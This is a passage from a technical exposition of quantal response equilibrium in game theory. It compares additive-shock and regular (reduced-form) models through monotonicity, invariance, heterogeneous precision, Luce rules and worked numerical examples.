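| Independent normal, unequal variances | yes | yes | no | monotone for two actions, not always for more |

All the shocks in the table have equal means once one fixes their location. Independence is a condition across players and invariance is a condition across games, so a modeller can combine both with any row.

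### Unequal variances and correlations

Exchangeability is the most debatable of these conditions, because a player may judge a familiar action accurately and an unfamiliar one poorly. Haile and colleagues also suggest that larger payoffs might come with larger shocks. With two actions, monotonicity still holds under unequal variances if the shocks are independent and normal, because the difference between the shocks is still symmetric around zero and the player therefore chooses the better action with probability above one half.

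With three actions, monotonicity can fail. Goeree and colleagues consider actions worth 1, 2 and 3 with independent normal shocks. The table gives the choice probabilities for three sets of variances.

| Variances of the three shocks | Action worth 1 | Action worth 2 | Action worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| 10, 10, 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 100, 10, 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

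In the first row, the player almost never takes the second-best action but takes the worst one about a quarter of the time. The second-best action nearly always looks worse than the best, whereas the worst action sometimes has a shock large enough to make it look better than both. In the last row, the player chooses the worst action most often. Goeree and colleagues print shares of about one half, zero and one half for the first row, which is the limit as the first variance grows without bound. Their shares for the other two rows are also limits, and the second row is in fact monotone. Their conclusion still holds after this correction, since standard deviations of 100, 50 and 0.1 give probabilities of 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, in the reverse order of the payoffs. In 2005 they knew of no systematic evidence of such behaviour.

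Correlation between shocks raises the same problem. If normal shocks have equal variances and every pair has the same correlation, they are exchangeable, but the correlation acts like a common term that cancels from every comparison. The choice rule is then the same as with independent normal shocks of a different variance. To represent similarity, some pairs of shocks must be more highly correlated than others.

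Suppose the seller who can charge 100, 101 or 160 faces three shocks with equal variances, with a correlation of 0.9 between the first two and none with the third. If all three prices are equally profitable and 100 improves slightly, 101 loses about three times as much probability as 160, a pattern that logit cannot produce. But when the prices are equally profitable, the seller charges 160 about 45% of the time and each of the others 27% or 28% of the time, so 160 remains the most common price even if it becomes very slightly less profitable than the others. Nested logit, a standard way to model similar options, can violate monotonicity too. A modeller who wants shocks to reflect similarity therefore has to give up the guarantee that better actions are more common.

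### Fitting any behaviour in a single game

Without exchangeability or some other restriction on the shocks, structural QRE can fit any choice probabilities that are all positive. Haile and colleagues prove this for mean-zero shocks in every finite game. The result holds even if the shocks must be independent across actions, or if they may be dependent but must have the same distribution for every action.

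The equilibrium condition does not make this harder, even though each player's behaviour affects the others. The target probabilities determine every player's expected payoffs, so it is enough to find, for each player separately, shocks that turn those payoffs into that player's target probabilities.

Suppose a player has two actions, and the first is worse than the second by an amount H ≥ 0. Let r be the target probability for the first action, which can be any number strictly between 0 and 1. For independent shocks, set the second action's shock to zero and choose a number α larger than H. Let the first action's shock be

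α with probability r, and −αr/(1 − r) with probability 1 − r.

The shock's mean is αr − αr = 0. The player takes the first action exactly when its shock is α, which happens with probability r. If the target probability is for the better action, the same construction works for the worse action with probability 1 − r. Doing this for each player completes the proof.

For example, suppose the two actions are worth 1 and 2, and the modeller wants the worse one to be chosen with probability 0.9. With α = 2, the worse action's shock is 2 with probability 0.9 and −18 otherwise. That action therefore appears to be worth 3 nine times out of ten, more than the better action's 2, and −17 the rest of the time.

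Identically distributed shocks can do the same if they are dependent. Let the second action's shock be uniform between −10 and 10. Let the first action's shock equal the second's plus 2, minus 20 if that sum exceeds 10. Each shock on its own is then uniform between −10 and 10, but the first exceeds the second by 2 with probability 0.9 and falls short of it by 18 with probability 0.1, as in the independent case. These shocks are not exchangeable, because swapping them would make the second action's shock larger with probability 0.9.

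Neither construction has a density. In this example, the player always chooses by a margin of at least 1, so adding independent disturbances of up to 0.4 in either direction to both shocks gives them a density without changing any choice. Haile and colleagues instead use mixtures of normal distributions, which also provide full support.

For more than two actions, the independent version orders the actions and gives each either a good or a bad shock. The shocks are sized so that a good one makes an action better than every later action, and a bad one makes it worse. The player therefore chooses the first action with a good shock, or the last action if there is none. For targets of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first action needs a good shock with probability 0.5. The second needs one with probability 0.6, because it can be chosen only when the first has a bad shock, which happens half the time.

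Whether a shock of 2 or −18 is contrived depends on what shocks represent. Someone who slightly prefers cycling to work over taking the bus on nine days out of ten, but strongly prefers the bus on the tenth because it rains, will usually cycle even if the bus is better on average. Goeree and colleagues regard violations of monotonicity as a weak form of anti-rationality. This is reasonable if shocks are errors of judgement, but the cyclist correctly chooses the better option each day.

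### What the result implies for testing

Haile and colleagues take their theorem to show that a good fit in a single game is informative only to the extent that the modeller's additional assumptions rule something out, and that testing the model requires stating those assumptions. They don't present it as a critique of QRE, and their reading seems right. The theorem would damage QRE if researchers chose a new shock distribution to suit each dataset, but nearly all assume independent and identically distributed shocks. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) reply that this standard assumption gives sharp, falsifiable predictions even when the distribution is left unspecified. In the matching pennies game with a prize of 9, for example, any such model implies that Row plays Up at least half the time.

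How much an assumption excludes depends on the game. Haile and colleagues illustrate this with a three-by-three game whose data McKelvey and Palfrey had fitted. The game is zero-sum, so the table gives only Row's payoffs.

| Row's payoff | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 15 | 0 | −2 |
| A2 | 0 | −15 | −1 |
| A3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Above a certain precision, logit QRE puts a probability close to zero on A2, since the action is disastrous if the opponent plays B2. The remaining probability can then be split between A1 and A3 in almost any way that makes A3 at least as common as A1, a restriction that exchangeability alone already imposes. If subjects avoid A2, as they might under many theories, a good fit of the logit model in this game is hardly evidence for the Gumbel distribution. Haile and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers work out the whole range of behaviour their specification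 allows in a game before interpreting its fit.

The theorem also matters for field data, from which researchers often want to infer payoffs. If any payoffs are compatible with any choice frequencies, the frequencies from one game contain no information about payoffs unless researchers restrict the shocks further. Experimenters avoid this problem because they set the payoffs themselves, apart from any tastes that money does not capture.

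Gui and Taşkesen try to restrict shocks by what players could learn about them. A retailer who posts one price at a time observes the profit at that price but not what other prices would have earned. The retailer can therefore learn how variable the forecasting error is at each price, but not how the errors at different prices move together. In Gui and Taşkesen's model, the player knows each shock's distribution separately and optimistically assumes the dependence between shocks that maximises the expected value of the best action, shock included. The model can again fit any behaviour if the sets of beliefs are unrestricted, but it becomes falsifiable when the modeller fixes the distribution of each action's shock. The construction with uniform shocks above fits any behaviour because the modeller can choose both the range of the shocks and their dependence, whereas here optimism determines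 the dependence. Their evidence comes from simulations, which do not test whether people are optimistic in this way.

### Predictions across games

Invariance makes structural QRE testable without assuming that shocks are exchangeable or independent across actions, or that their distribution follows a particular formula. Suppose a player has the same actions in two games with different payoffs. The observed frequencies of play determine the player's expected payoff from each action in each game. The actions can then be ranked by how much their expected payoffs changed from the first game to the second, with the largest increase first. Haile and colleagues show that, for every k, the total probability of the first k actions must be at least as high in the second game as in the first. They call these totals rank-cumulative probabilities.

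To see why, hold the shocks fixed and suppose that one of the first k actions was best in the first game. In the second game, this action has gained at least as much as every action outside the first k, so it still beats all of them, and the best action must be among the first k. Since this is true for every draw of the shocks, and invariance means the shocks have the same distribution in both games, the total probability of the first k actions cannot fall.

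For example, suppose three actions were all worth 4 and are now worth 6, 5 and 2. Neither the first action's share nor the combined share of the first two can fall, so the third action's share cannot rise. The second action's share can rise or fall. If the observed shares change from 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 to 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45, the first action's share rises as required, but the combined share of the first two falls from 0.60 to 0.55. No additive model with invariant shocks can produce these data, whatever the shocks' variances and correlations.

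The test does not require predicting how opponents will react to the new payoffs, because it uses their observed behaviour. If only one action's expected payoff rises, the test reduces to responsiveness. It is more useful than responsiveness in practice, since changing a game usually alters the expected payoffs of several actions at once.

*Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2016) also assumes invariance and compares games by means of a property called cyclic monotonicity. Its simplest version follows directly from maximisation. Suppose the player handled each game by copying, shock for shock, the choices that are optimal in the other. Neither substitution could raise the player's average payoff including shocks. Adding up the two inequalities cancels the shocks and leaves

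Σ_j (u′_j − u_j)(P′_j − P_j) ≥ 0,

where the primes denote the second game. Payoffs and probabilities must therefore move together on the whole. For two games this is weaker than the rank-cumulative conditions, which imply it, but cyclic monotonicity also applies to longer cycles of games.

A third approach removes actions instead of changing payoffs. If a player loses an option and nothing else changes, each remaining action should be chosen at least as often as before. Other restrictions are less obvious. With three actions, let s be the probability of choosing the third when all are available, and let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities of choosing it when the only alternative is the first or the second, respectively. Then 1 + s must be at least s₁ + s₂, because 1 − s₁ − s₂ + s is the probability that the third action is worse than both of the others. Haile and colleagues extend a theorem about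 individual choice to show that a full set of such inequalities is necessary and sufficient for consistency with QRE in suitable experiments. Observing choices from all three actions and from each pair gives nine restrictions.

This approach assumes that removing an action leaves the joint distribution of the other shocks unchanged, which is a weaker assumption than invariance. But it works only if removing an action also leaves the expected payoffs of the remaining actions unchanged. One can ensure this by making each opponent's payoff depend only on that opponent's own action, or by letting the player move first in a two-stage game, so that the second player's response to each remaining action stays the same.

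Invariance is a strong assumption if people are more attentive when more is at stake, or if larger sums bring larger errors. But a modeller who lets shocks grow in proportion to payoff differences gives up the idea that costly mistakes are rarer. As a compromise, Haile and colleagues suggest that experiments change only the opponent's payoffs and assume that the player's own shock distribution stays the same. In matching pennies, one could vary Column's payoffs and check whether Row plays Up more often whenever Column plays Left more often. Assuming that Row's shock distribution stays fixed in this case is easier to accept than full invariance, because Row's stakes change only through Column's behaviour.

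### Properties of every additive model

With invariance, any choice rule that comes from additive shocks with a density has three properties, which Goeree and colleagues derive from the choice-probability integral.

1. Translation invariance: added constants have no effect, because only payoff differences enter the comparison.
2. Symmetric cross-effects: a small increase in the payoff of k changes the probability of j by as much as the same increase in the payoff of j changes the probability of k. In symbols, ∂P_j/∂u_k = ∂P_k/∂u_j.
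3. Strong substitutability: differentiating P_j with respect to the payoffs of ℓ different other actions gives a result that is non-negative if ℓ is even and non-positive if ℓ is odd.

The symmetry arises because j and k gain from each other only at shock draws where they are nearly tied for best. If k improves slightly, the choice switches from j to k only at draws where j was best and k was almost as good. The same holds with j and k reversed. Both effects depend on the density of the shocks at which j and k tie for first place, so they are equal.

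For ℓ = 1, strong substitutability means that improving one action never makes another more likely to be chosen. A maximiser who preferred some other action to j has no reason to switch to j when a third action improves. For ℓ = 2, it means that improving k lowers the probability of j by less if another action l is already attractive, because l is already chosen in some of the draws where k would otherwise have replaced j.

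Goeree and colleagues object that these properties follow from adding the shocks rather than from any economic principle, and that some may be false. An error of 25 cents is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars, which is evidence against translation invariance. If shocks multiply positive payoffs instead of adding to them, the player still maximises, but errors grow with the stakes. With a suitable shock distribution, this gives the power version of the Luce ratio rule. Goeree and colleagues also see no reason why raising the payoff of one action should always make every other action less likely.

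The second objection is weaker than the first if we assume that players maximise, because strong substitutability is close to what choosing the best available option means. It is stronger if players make mistakes that depend on how the options compare. Haile and colleagues point out that all three properties rely on invariance. If the shock distribution may change whenever payoffs do, the additive model can reproduce any response to a change in payoffs, including responses that violate them.

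### Populations with different precisions

Experimenters usually pool choices from many subjects, some of whom are presumably more precise than others. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2009) models these differences with logit players who vary in precision and know the distribution of precision in the population. It also considers a version in which players underestimate how precise the others are.

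Pooling logit players with different values of λ does not produce another logit player. Suppose half of a population has λ = ln 2 and the other half has λ = ln 16, and they choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0. The first group chooses the better action with odds of 2 to 1 and the second with odds of 16 to 1, so its overall share is 0.80 and its overall odds are 4.1 to 1. If a third action worth 2 becomes available, most of the second group chooses it. The players who still choose one of the original two actions are mainly from the first group, so the odds between those actions fall to 2.35 to 1, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

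Golman's result that no independent and identically distributed shocks can reproduce the average behaviour of a mixed population is stronger, and applies once there are at least four actions. It holds because the differences ε₁ − ε₂ and ε₃ − ε₄ are independent for a single player with independent shocks, but not across a mixed population. If the first difference is large, it probably belongs to a noisy person, whose second difference is likely to be large as well.

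Let g(t) be the average of cos(t(ε₁ − ε₂)) for one type of person. The average of cos(t(ε₁ − ε₂ + ε₃ − ε₄)) for that type is then g(t)². If shocks were independent and identically distributed in the population as a whole, the average of g(t)² across types would equal the square of the average of g(t), which is possible only if g(t) is the same for everyone. Since the choice rule determines the joint distribution of shock differences, any gap between these two quantities must affect choice probabilities for some payoffs.

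The population's behaviour still fits an additive model with exchangeable shocks. In this model, a representative player draws a precision at random from the population, then draws Gumbel shocks that are independent given that precision, each with its mean subtracted. The shared precision makes the shocks dependent overall, but permuting them doesn't change their joint distribution, so monotonicity still holds. Golman shows more generally that the average satisfies interiority, continuity, responsiveness and monotonicity if every member of the population does. Differences in precision are therefore a good reason to drop independence across actions but keep exchangeability.

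Mixed populations also complicate tests of invariance. *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality* (Golman, 2011) uses a symmetric two-player game from a 1972 experiment by Guyer and Rapoport, in which one action is always worth 1 more than the other and 90% of subjects chose it. A single logit precision of ln 9, or about 2.2, fits this exactly. So does a population in which half the people have a precision of about 1.52 and the other half about 3.85, for an average of 2.68. Golman proves that when logit players differ in precision and have two actions, the single fitted precision is always below their average, because noisier people make a disproportionate share of the mistakes.

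The size of this bias depends on the stakes. If all payoffs in the game were a hundred times smaller, the same mixed population would yield a fitted precision of about 2.68. If they were ten times larger, it would yield about 1.59, because nearly all the remaining mistakes would come from the noisier half. Everyone's shock distribution is the same in each version, but a researcher who fitted one precision to each might conclude that people become less precise as the stakes rise, and so that invariance fails. A fitted precision that varies between games is therefore evidence against a single logit rule for everyone, but not necessarily against invariance.

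## The case for restricting the response function directly

With unequal variances, correlated shocks or mixed populations, players may no longer choose better actions more often. In 2005, Goeree and colleagues proposed to require the choice rule itself to favor better actions in this way, and to have three other properties, without specifying where the noise comes from. They call this the reduced-form approach, as opposed to the structural approach of deriving the rule from payoff shocks. A choice rule with all four properties is regular, and a QRE built from regular choice rules is a regular QRE.

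### The four axioms

Let P_j(u) be the probability that a player takes action j when the expected payoff vector is u. The axioms must hold at every u.

1. Interiority: P_j(u) > 0 for every action j.
2. Continuity: P_j(u) is a continuous and differentiable function of u.
3. Responsiveness: ∂P_j/∂u_j > 0, so raising one action's expected payoff, with the others fixed, raises its probability.
4. Monotonicity: if u_j > u_k, then P_j(u) > P_k(u).

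Interiority ensures that no single observed choice can refute the model. Continuity guarantees, by Brouwer's theorem, that every finite game has a regular QRE for any regular choice rules. These two axioms are mostly technical, and the economic content is in the other two.

Neither responsiveness nor monotonicity implies the other. A player with two actions might take the better one with probability 1/2 + d/(2 + 2d²), where d is the difference in expected payoff. This probability is above one half whenever the payoffs differ, so the rule is monotone. But it peaks at 0.75 when d is 1 and falls to 0.65 when d is 3, so the rule is not responsive. A logit rule that adds a fixed bonus of 2 to the first action's payoff is responsive, but it is not monotone, because the player chooses the first action more often even when it is worth 1 less than the second.

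Continuity and monotonicity together imply that actions with equal expected payoffs have equal probabilities. If j were more likely than k at a tie, a small enough increase in k's payoff would make k the better action but, by continuity, still less likely than j, which would violate monotonicity.

Logit and probit are regular, as is every rule that comes from exchangeable shocks with full support. Golman showed that averaging over a mixed population also preserves regularity, though not the logit form.

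### The regular region in matching pennies

Monotonicity alone confines the equilibria of matching pennies to a small region. Row's gain from Up is 12p − 2, so Row plays Up more than half the time exactly when p is above 1/6. Column's gain from Left is 2 − 4q, so Column plays Left more than half the time exactly when q is below 1/2.

Suppose q were 1/2 or less. Then p would be at least 1/2, which is above 1/6, so Row would play Up more than half the time, a contradiction. Hence q is above 1/2. Column's condition then puts p below 1/2, and Row's puts it above 1/6. Every regular QRE therefore satisfies

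1/6 < p < 1/2 and 1/2 < q < 1.

This rectangle is 1/3 wide and 1/2 high, so it covers one sixth of the square of possible outcomes. Nash equilibrium and uniform play are two of its corners.

Regular rules can produce every point in the rectangle, and so can logit rules if each player has a separate precision. Take p = 0.3 and q = 0.9. Row's gain from Up is then 1.6, and odds of 9 to 1 require a precision of ln 9/1.6, or about 1.37. Column's gain from Right is also 1.6, and odds of 7 to 3 require a precision of about 0.53. If both players had the same precision, q could not exceed about 0.78 under logit. The same calculation works for probit, or for any other independent and identically distributed shocks with full support, because some noise scale always matches the observed odds. If each player has a separate noise scale, choice frequencies from this game therefore contain no information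 about the shape of the noise.

Changing the payoffs moves the region. If the prize for (Up, Left) is 0 instead of 9, Row's gain from Up is 3p − 2, and the same reasoning gives 1/2 < p < 2/3 and 0 < q < 1/2. The two rectangles touch only at the corner where both players choose uniformly. Row must therefore play Up more than half the time when the prize is 9 and less than half the time when it is 0. This prediction holds even if the players' choice rules differ between the two games.

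For a prize X of at least 1, the region covers (X − 1)/(4X + 12) of the square. The region shrinks to the single point (1/2, 1/2) in the symmetric game, where X is 1, and its share of the square approaches a quarter as X grows.

### Raising a player's own payoff

If the choice rules stay the same when payoffs change, responsiveness gives a stronger result. Goeree and colleagues prove that in every regular QRE of matching pennies, raising X makes Row play Up more often and Column play Left less often.

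Up is worth (X + 1)p − 1 to Row and Down is worth 1 − 2p, so a rise in p makes Up more valuable and Down less valuable. By responsiveness, both changes make Row play Up more often. Row's response q is therefore an increasing function of p. By the same reasoning, Column's response p is a decreasing function of q. An increasing curve and a decreasing curve can cross only once, so each value of X has exactly one equilibrium.

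Suppose X rises but q does not. Column would then play Left at least as often as before. Up would be worth strictly more to Row, since X is larger and p is positive, and Down would be worth no more. Row would therefore play Up more often, which contradicts the assumption that q does not rise. So q rises, and Column responds by playing Left less.

The proof doesn't use monotonicity, so the own-payoff effect would also appear among players with a fixed bias towards one action. The proof does rely on the structure of matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other does not. Haile and colleagues point out that in other games, raising an action's payoffs can change the opponents' play so much that its expected payoff falls.

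Raising an action's payoff can make players choose it less often without violating responsiveness. Consider a stag hunt where a hare is worth 3 and a shared stag is worth 4. With a logit precision of 5, the game has three symmetric equilibria. In the middle one, which is unstable, each hunter chooses stag 83% of the time, and stag has an expected payoff of 3.32. If a shared stag becomes worth 5, the middle equilibrium moves to 62% and the expected payoff of stag falls to 3.10. The hunters choose stag less often because its expected payoff is lower, which is consistent with responsiveness. A researcher who looked only at the payoff table would expect them to choose stag more often, and would wrongly conclude that the axiom had failed.

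### Errors that grow with the stakes

Goeree and colleagues reject additivity mainly because errors may grow with the stakes, which shocks that multiply payoffs allow for. Suppose all expected payoffs are positive, and the player takes the action with the highest product u_j·ε_j, where ε_j is a positive shock. Taking logarithms does not change which action comes first, so the player maximises

ln u_j + ln ε_j.

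This is an additive model in the logarithm of payoffs. If the terms ln ε_j are independent Gumbel shocks, the logit formula applies with ln u_j in place of u_j. Since exp(λ ln u_j) equals u_j^λ, the choice probabilities are

P_j = u_j^λ / Σ_k u_k^λ.

Under the power rule, the odds of choosing one action over another are the ratio of their payoffs raised to the power λ. The Luce ratio rule is the case λ = 1. If λ is 2, the odds of choosing an action worth 2 over one worth 1 are 4 to 1, and so are the odds of choosing 200 over 100. A logit player with odds of 4 to 1 in the first choice would have odds of 4^100 to 1 in the second, and so would practically never make a mistake there.

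To allow for negative payoffs, Goeree and colleagues replace the power with any strictly positive and strictly increasing function g:

P_j = g(u_j) / Σ_k g(u_k).

If g is differentiable with a positive slope, this generalised Luce rule satisfies all four axioms. Every probability is positive because g is positive. An action with a higher payoff has a higher value of g and therefore a higher probability, and raising an action's payoff raises its share of the total.

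The generalised rule breaks two of the three properties that additive models with invariant shocks must have. The first is translation invariance, which only an exponential g satisfies. The second is the symmetry of cross-effects. Differentiating the formula gives

∂P_j/∂u_k = −P_j P_k g′(u_k)/g(u_k).

Swapping j and k replaces g′(u_k)/g(u_k) with g′(u_j)/g(u_j). The two effects are equal at all payoffs only if g′/g is constant, which again makes g exponential and the rule logit. Under the power rule, g′/g is λ/u. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 2. A small increase in the worse action's payoff then reduces the better action's probability by twice as much as the same increase in the better action's payoff reduces the worse action's probability.

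Strong substitutability survives, because the payoffs of other actions appear only in the denominator. The generalised rule also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

Players who follow a generalised Luce rule can still be maximisers. Adding Gumbel shocks to ln g(u_j) produces the rule, just as adding them to ln u_j produces the power rule. So in this family, choosing between additive and reduced-form models means choosing the scale on which shocks are added. This scale does not reflect attitudes to risk, because g applies to the expected payoff of an action and not to each prize.

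Other regular rules break strong substitutability as well. Goeree and colleagues construct one for three actions, in which P₁ is proportional to

exp(u₁)/(1 + u₂² + u₃²),

with the corresponding expressions for P₂ and P₃. The table shows what happens when the first two actions are worth 1 and 0 and the third improves.

| Expected payoff of third action | First action | Second action | Third action |
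|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 72.4% | 17.8% | 9.8% |
| −0.5 | 74.4% | 15.2% | 10.4% |

The third action is chosen more often, as responsiveness requires, but so is the first, which strong substitutability rules out. The formula has no behavioural justification and serves only to prove that regularity allows both increases.

### Whether the two approaches allow the same behaviour

These differences all concern changes in payoffs. Goeree and colleagues left open whether the approaches also differ within a single game, or whether additive shocks that lead to a monotone choice rule can generate every regular QRE of that game.

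If no player has more than two actions, one can match the choice probabilities in a regular QRE by adjusting each player's noise scale, as in matching pennies. This is possible because each player in a regular QRE takes the better action more than half the time, or each action half the time if the two are equally good.

Velez and Brown (2018), in *Empirical Equilibrium*, prove that in any finite game, a profile of positive choice probabilities is a regular QRE if and only if every player assigns higher probabilities to actions with higher expected payoffs and equal probabilities to actions with equal expected payoffs.

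A profile is a QRE if each player's choice probabilities rise with the expected payoffs that the profile gives their actions. One can prove this by constructing suitable choice rules from cost functions, but the generalised Luce rule gives a shorter proof. Because a player's probabilities rise with the payoffs, one can draw a smooth, positive and increasing curve g whose value at each action's expected payoff is the probability of that action. These values add up to 1, so the rule returns the original probabilities. Doing this for every player makes the profile a QRE.

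In a single game, then, responsiveness and continuity do not restrict behaviour beyond what monotonicity requires. IIA adds no restriction either, because the rules in this proof satisfy it. Any data from one game that fit a regular rule also fit a regular rule that satisfies IIA, so testing IIA requires choices from more than one set of actions or payoffs.

### A game that separates them

*The paradox of monotone structural QRE* answers the open question by showing that whenever at least one player has three or more actions, some games have monotone behaviour that no monotone additive model can produce. Its main example has three actions for Row and two for Column.

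| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 5, 1 | 1, 0 |
| a2 | 5, 1 | 2, 0 |
| a3 | 5, 1 | 4, 0 |

Column does better with b1 whatever Row does. Row gets 5 from every action if Column plays b1, so Row's choice matters only if Column makes a mistake. Suppose Column plays b1 with probability 0.99. Row's three actions are then worth 4.96, 4.97 and 4.99. If Row plays them with probabilities 0.03, 0.35 and 0.62, both players choose better actions more often than worse ones, so this profile is a regular QRE.

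A logit rule cannot generate this profile, which gives a2 a probability of 0.35, because logit allows a2 at most 1/3. The payoff gap between a2 and a3 is twice the gap between a1 and a2, so if the odds of a2 over a1 are r, the odds of a3 over a2 are r². The three probabilities are then in the ratio 1 : r : r³, and the probability of a2 is r/(1 + r + r³). This equals 1/3 when r is 1 and falls as r rises.

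The same cap applies to every additive model with exchangeable shocks. Any three shock values L < M < H can be assigned to the actions in six ways, and exchangeability makes all six equally likely.

| Shocks to a1, a2, a3 | When does Row choose a2? |
|---|---|
| L, M, H | never, because a3 has a higher payoff and a higher shock |
| M, L, H | never, for the same reason |
| H, L, M | never, for the same reason |
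| H, M, L | only if H − M is below 0.01 |
| L, H, M | only if H − M is above 0.02 |
| M, H, L | only if H − L is above 0.02 |

The difference H − M cannot be both below 0.01 and above 0.02, so Row chooses a2 in at most two of the six cases. This is true for any three values, so the overall probability of a2 is at most 1/3.

The cap also applies to monotone additive models whose shocks are not exchangeable. The argument starts from three equal payoffs, where monotonicity gives each action a probability of 1/3, and keeps the shock distribution fixed.

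1. Raise the payoff of a3 by 0.02. Since a1 and a2 are still tied, they must remain equally likely, so a3 takes the same amount of probability from each. Call this amount A.
2. Return to equal payoffs and lower the payoff of a1 by 0.01. Now a2 and a3 are tied, so each takes the same amount from a1. Call this amount B.
3. B cannot exceed A. At any shock draw where Row switches from a1 to a3 because a3 has become 0.01 better than a1, Row would also switch if a3 alone had become 0.02 better.
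4. In the actual game, both changes happen together. Action a2 loses A to a3 and gains at most B from a1, so its probability is at most 1/3 − A + B, which is no more than 1/3.

With K actions, Velez and Brown use a similar game to obtain a cap of 1/K.

A single generalised Luce rule can produce the whole profile. Let g be any smooth, positive and increasing function with these values:

| Expected payoff | 0 | 1 | 4.96 | 4.97 | 4.99 |
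|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3 | 35 | 62 |

The last three values for Row add up to 100 and give probabilities of 0.03, 0.35 and 0.62. Column gets 1 from b1 and 0 from b2, so Column plays b1 with probability 0.99/(0.99 + 0.01) = 0.99.

The result does not depend on tiny payoff differences, although this g looks contrived because it rises almost twelvefold between 4.96 and 4.97. If Column plays b1 only 60% of the time, Row's actions are worth 3.4, 3.8 and 4.6, and the cap on a2 is still 1/3. A much flatter g then gives Row the same three probabilities.

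The profile is odd because Row responds more to the smaller gap, between a1 and a2, than to the larger one, between a2 and a3. Someone who first eliminates the worst option and then chooses carelessly among the rest might behave like this. Velez and Brown report no data in which people do, so their theorem shows only that misspecification is possible. But in this game the cap excludes a third of the set of Row's monotone choice probabilities, measured by area.

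The gap also persists as play approaches Nash equilibrium. If Column always plays b1, any mixture by Row is a Nash equilibrium. Regular QRE can come arbitrarily close to every such equilibrium in which Row plays a3 at least as often as a2, and a2 at least as often as a1. Monotone additive models cannot approach those in which Row plays a2 with probability above 1/3. Refinements based on vanishing trembles keep only the equilibrium in which Row plays a3 for certain. In a later version of the 2018 paper, Velez and Brown conclude that play in an experiment may move towards best responses while the estimated logit precision does not rise, because the logit model cannot reproduce that movement.

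### How much regularity rules out

Regular QRE is general enough to accommodate such behaviour, but this generality also weakens its predictions. Monotonicity restricts only the order of a player's choice frequencies. If Row's gain from Up is positive, the axioms allow Row to play Up 51% or 99% of the time. Uniform play is always on the boundary of what regular QRE allows, so very noisy data can hardly refute the model.

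Monotonicity, the requirement that players choose better actions more often, can be a substantial restriction because each player's choices affect the others' expected payoffs. *S Equilibrium* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023) discusses a game in which two players each choose A or B. A player who chooses A against B gets 2, a player who chooses B against A gets 1, and both get nothing if they choose the same action. If each plays A with probability p, A is worth 2(1 − p) and B is worth p, so A is better exactly when p is below 2/3. Monotonicity requires p to be above 1/2 exactly when A is better, so every symmetric regular QRE has p between 1/2 and 2/3.

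In one of their laboratory games, no regular QRE fits the data. Both players choose R, B or Y. The table gives Row's payoffs, and Column's payoffs mirror them.

| Row's payoff | R | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Y | 80 | 100 | 40 |

Let r, b and y be the probabilities of R, B and Y in a symmetric equilibrium. Y is worth 20(b − r) + 30y more than R, and 20(y − r) more than B. If B were the most common action, Y would be worth more than R, so y would exceed r. But then Y would also be worth more than B and so be more common than B, a contradiction. B therefore can't be the most common choice in a symmetric regular QRE, whatever the choice rule, yet subjects chose it 88% of the time.

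The assumption of correct beliefs appears to be at fault, not the axioms on the choice rule. Subjects reported that, on average, they expected others to choose B only about half the time, and B was the best reply to that average belief.

Goeree and García-Pola also object to researchers picking a choice rule after seeing the data and then reporting how closely its prediction fits, because this hides the range of outcomes that other regular rules could have matched. They recommend showing the whole set of regular predictions. Goeree and Louis, in *M Equilibrium* (2018), develop this set into a separate theory, while Friedman and Mauersberger narrow the set by adding symmetry axioms.

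Monotonicity is also hard to test. A researcher can easily see which action subjects choose more often, but has to estimate the opponents' whole distribution of play to know which action was worth more. Velez and Brown note that this takes large datasets in games with many actions. The test is easier if one action weakly dominates another, that is, if it is never worse and sometimes better. Monotonicity then requires subjects to choose the dominating action at least as often as the other, whatever the opponents do. Using this test, Velez and Brown found violations in second-price auction experiments.

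They do not find such violations surprising, since people round numbers, respond to framing and care about others' payoffs. They suggest the weaker requirement that a better action be chosen at least m times as often as a worse one, where m is between 0 and 1. Setting m to 1 gives a weak form of monotonicity, and setting it to 0 removes the restriction.

### Similar actions and duplicates

Regularity also has a problem usually attributed to IIA. If the seller's prices of 100, 101 and 160 are equally profitable and 100 then becomes more profitable, 101 and 160 are still tied. Every regular rule must therefore reduce both their probabilities by the same amount, however similar 101 is to 100.

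Duplicate actions cause the same problem. If the modeller lists one of two equally good actions twice, every regular rule raises that action's total probability from 1/2 to 2/3. Dropping IIA while keeping the other axioms does not remove the effect, because it follows from continuity and monotonicity.

### What stays fixed when payoffs change

Haile and colleagues object to the comparison between the two approaches because Goeree and colleagues implicitly assume invariance for additive models but do not impose it on regular QRE. Invariance forces additive models to satisfy the properties that some regular rules violate. Without it, additive models need not satisfy them, and even the rule under which raising the third action's payoff makes the first action more likely would have an additive representation.

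This objection is correct, but users of regular QRE must also hold something fixed when they compare games. The own-payoff proof, for example, requires Row to use the same choice rule P at every prize. Fixing P is a weaker assumption than fixing the shock distribution, since it allows errors to grow with the stakes, as long as the same payoffs always lead to the same choice probabilities. The reduced-form approach is therefore better for comparing games with very different stakes, although a researcher who estimates a new P for each game loses the predictions of responsiveness.

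The same objection applies only partly to the result about the middle action. The general argument for the cap compares choices at several payoff vectors, so it works only if the shock distribution is the same at each. The permutation argument uses only the payoffs of the game being played, so with exchangeable shocks the cap of 1/3 holds even if their distribution changes from game to game. To explain a middle action chosen with probability above 1/3, a modeller would have to give up exchangeable shocks, add the shocks to a transformed payoff such as ln g(u), or stop using additive shocks.

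## The case for replacing random shocks with a cost function

A modeller who gives up additive shocks can still treat players as maximisers, by letting them choose probabilities directly and pay for precision. Entropy plays this role for the logit rule. More generally, the player chooses P to maximise

Σ P_j u_j − V(P),

where V is a convex cost function. A QRE is then a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each player's payoff includes this cost. At the optimum, u_j minus the marginal cost ∂V/∂P_j is the same for every action the player uses, and no higher for any unused action.

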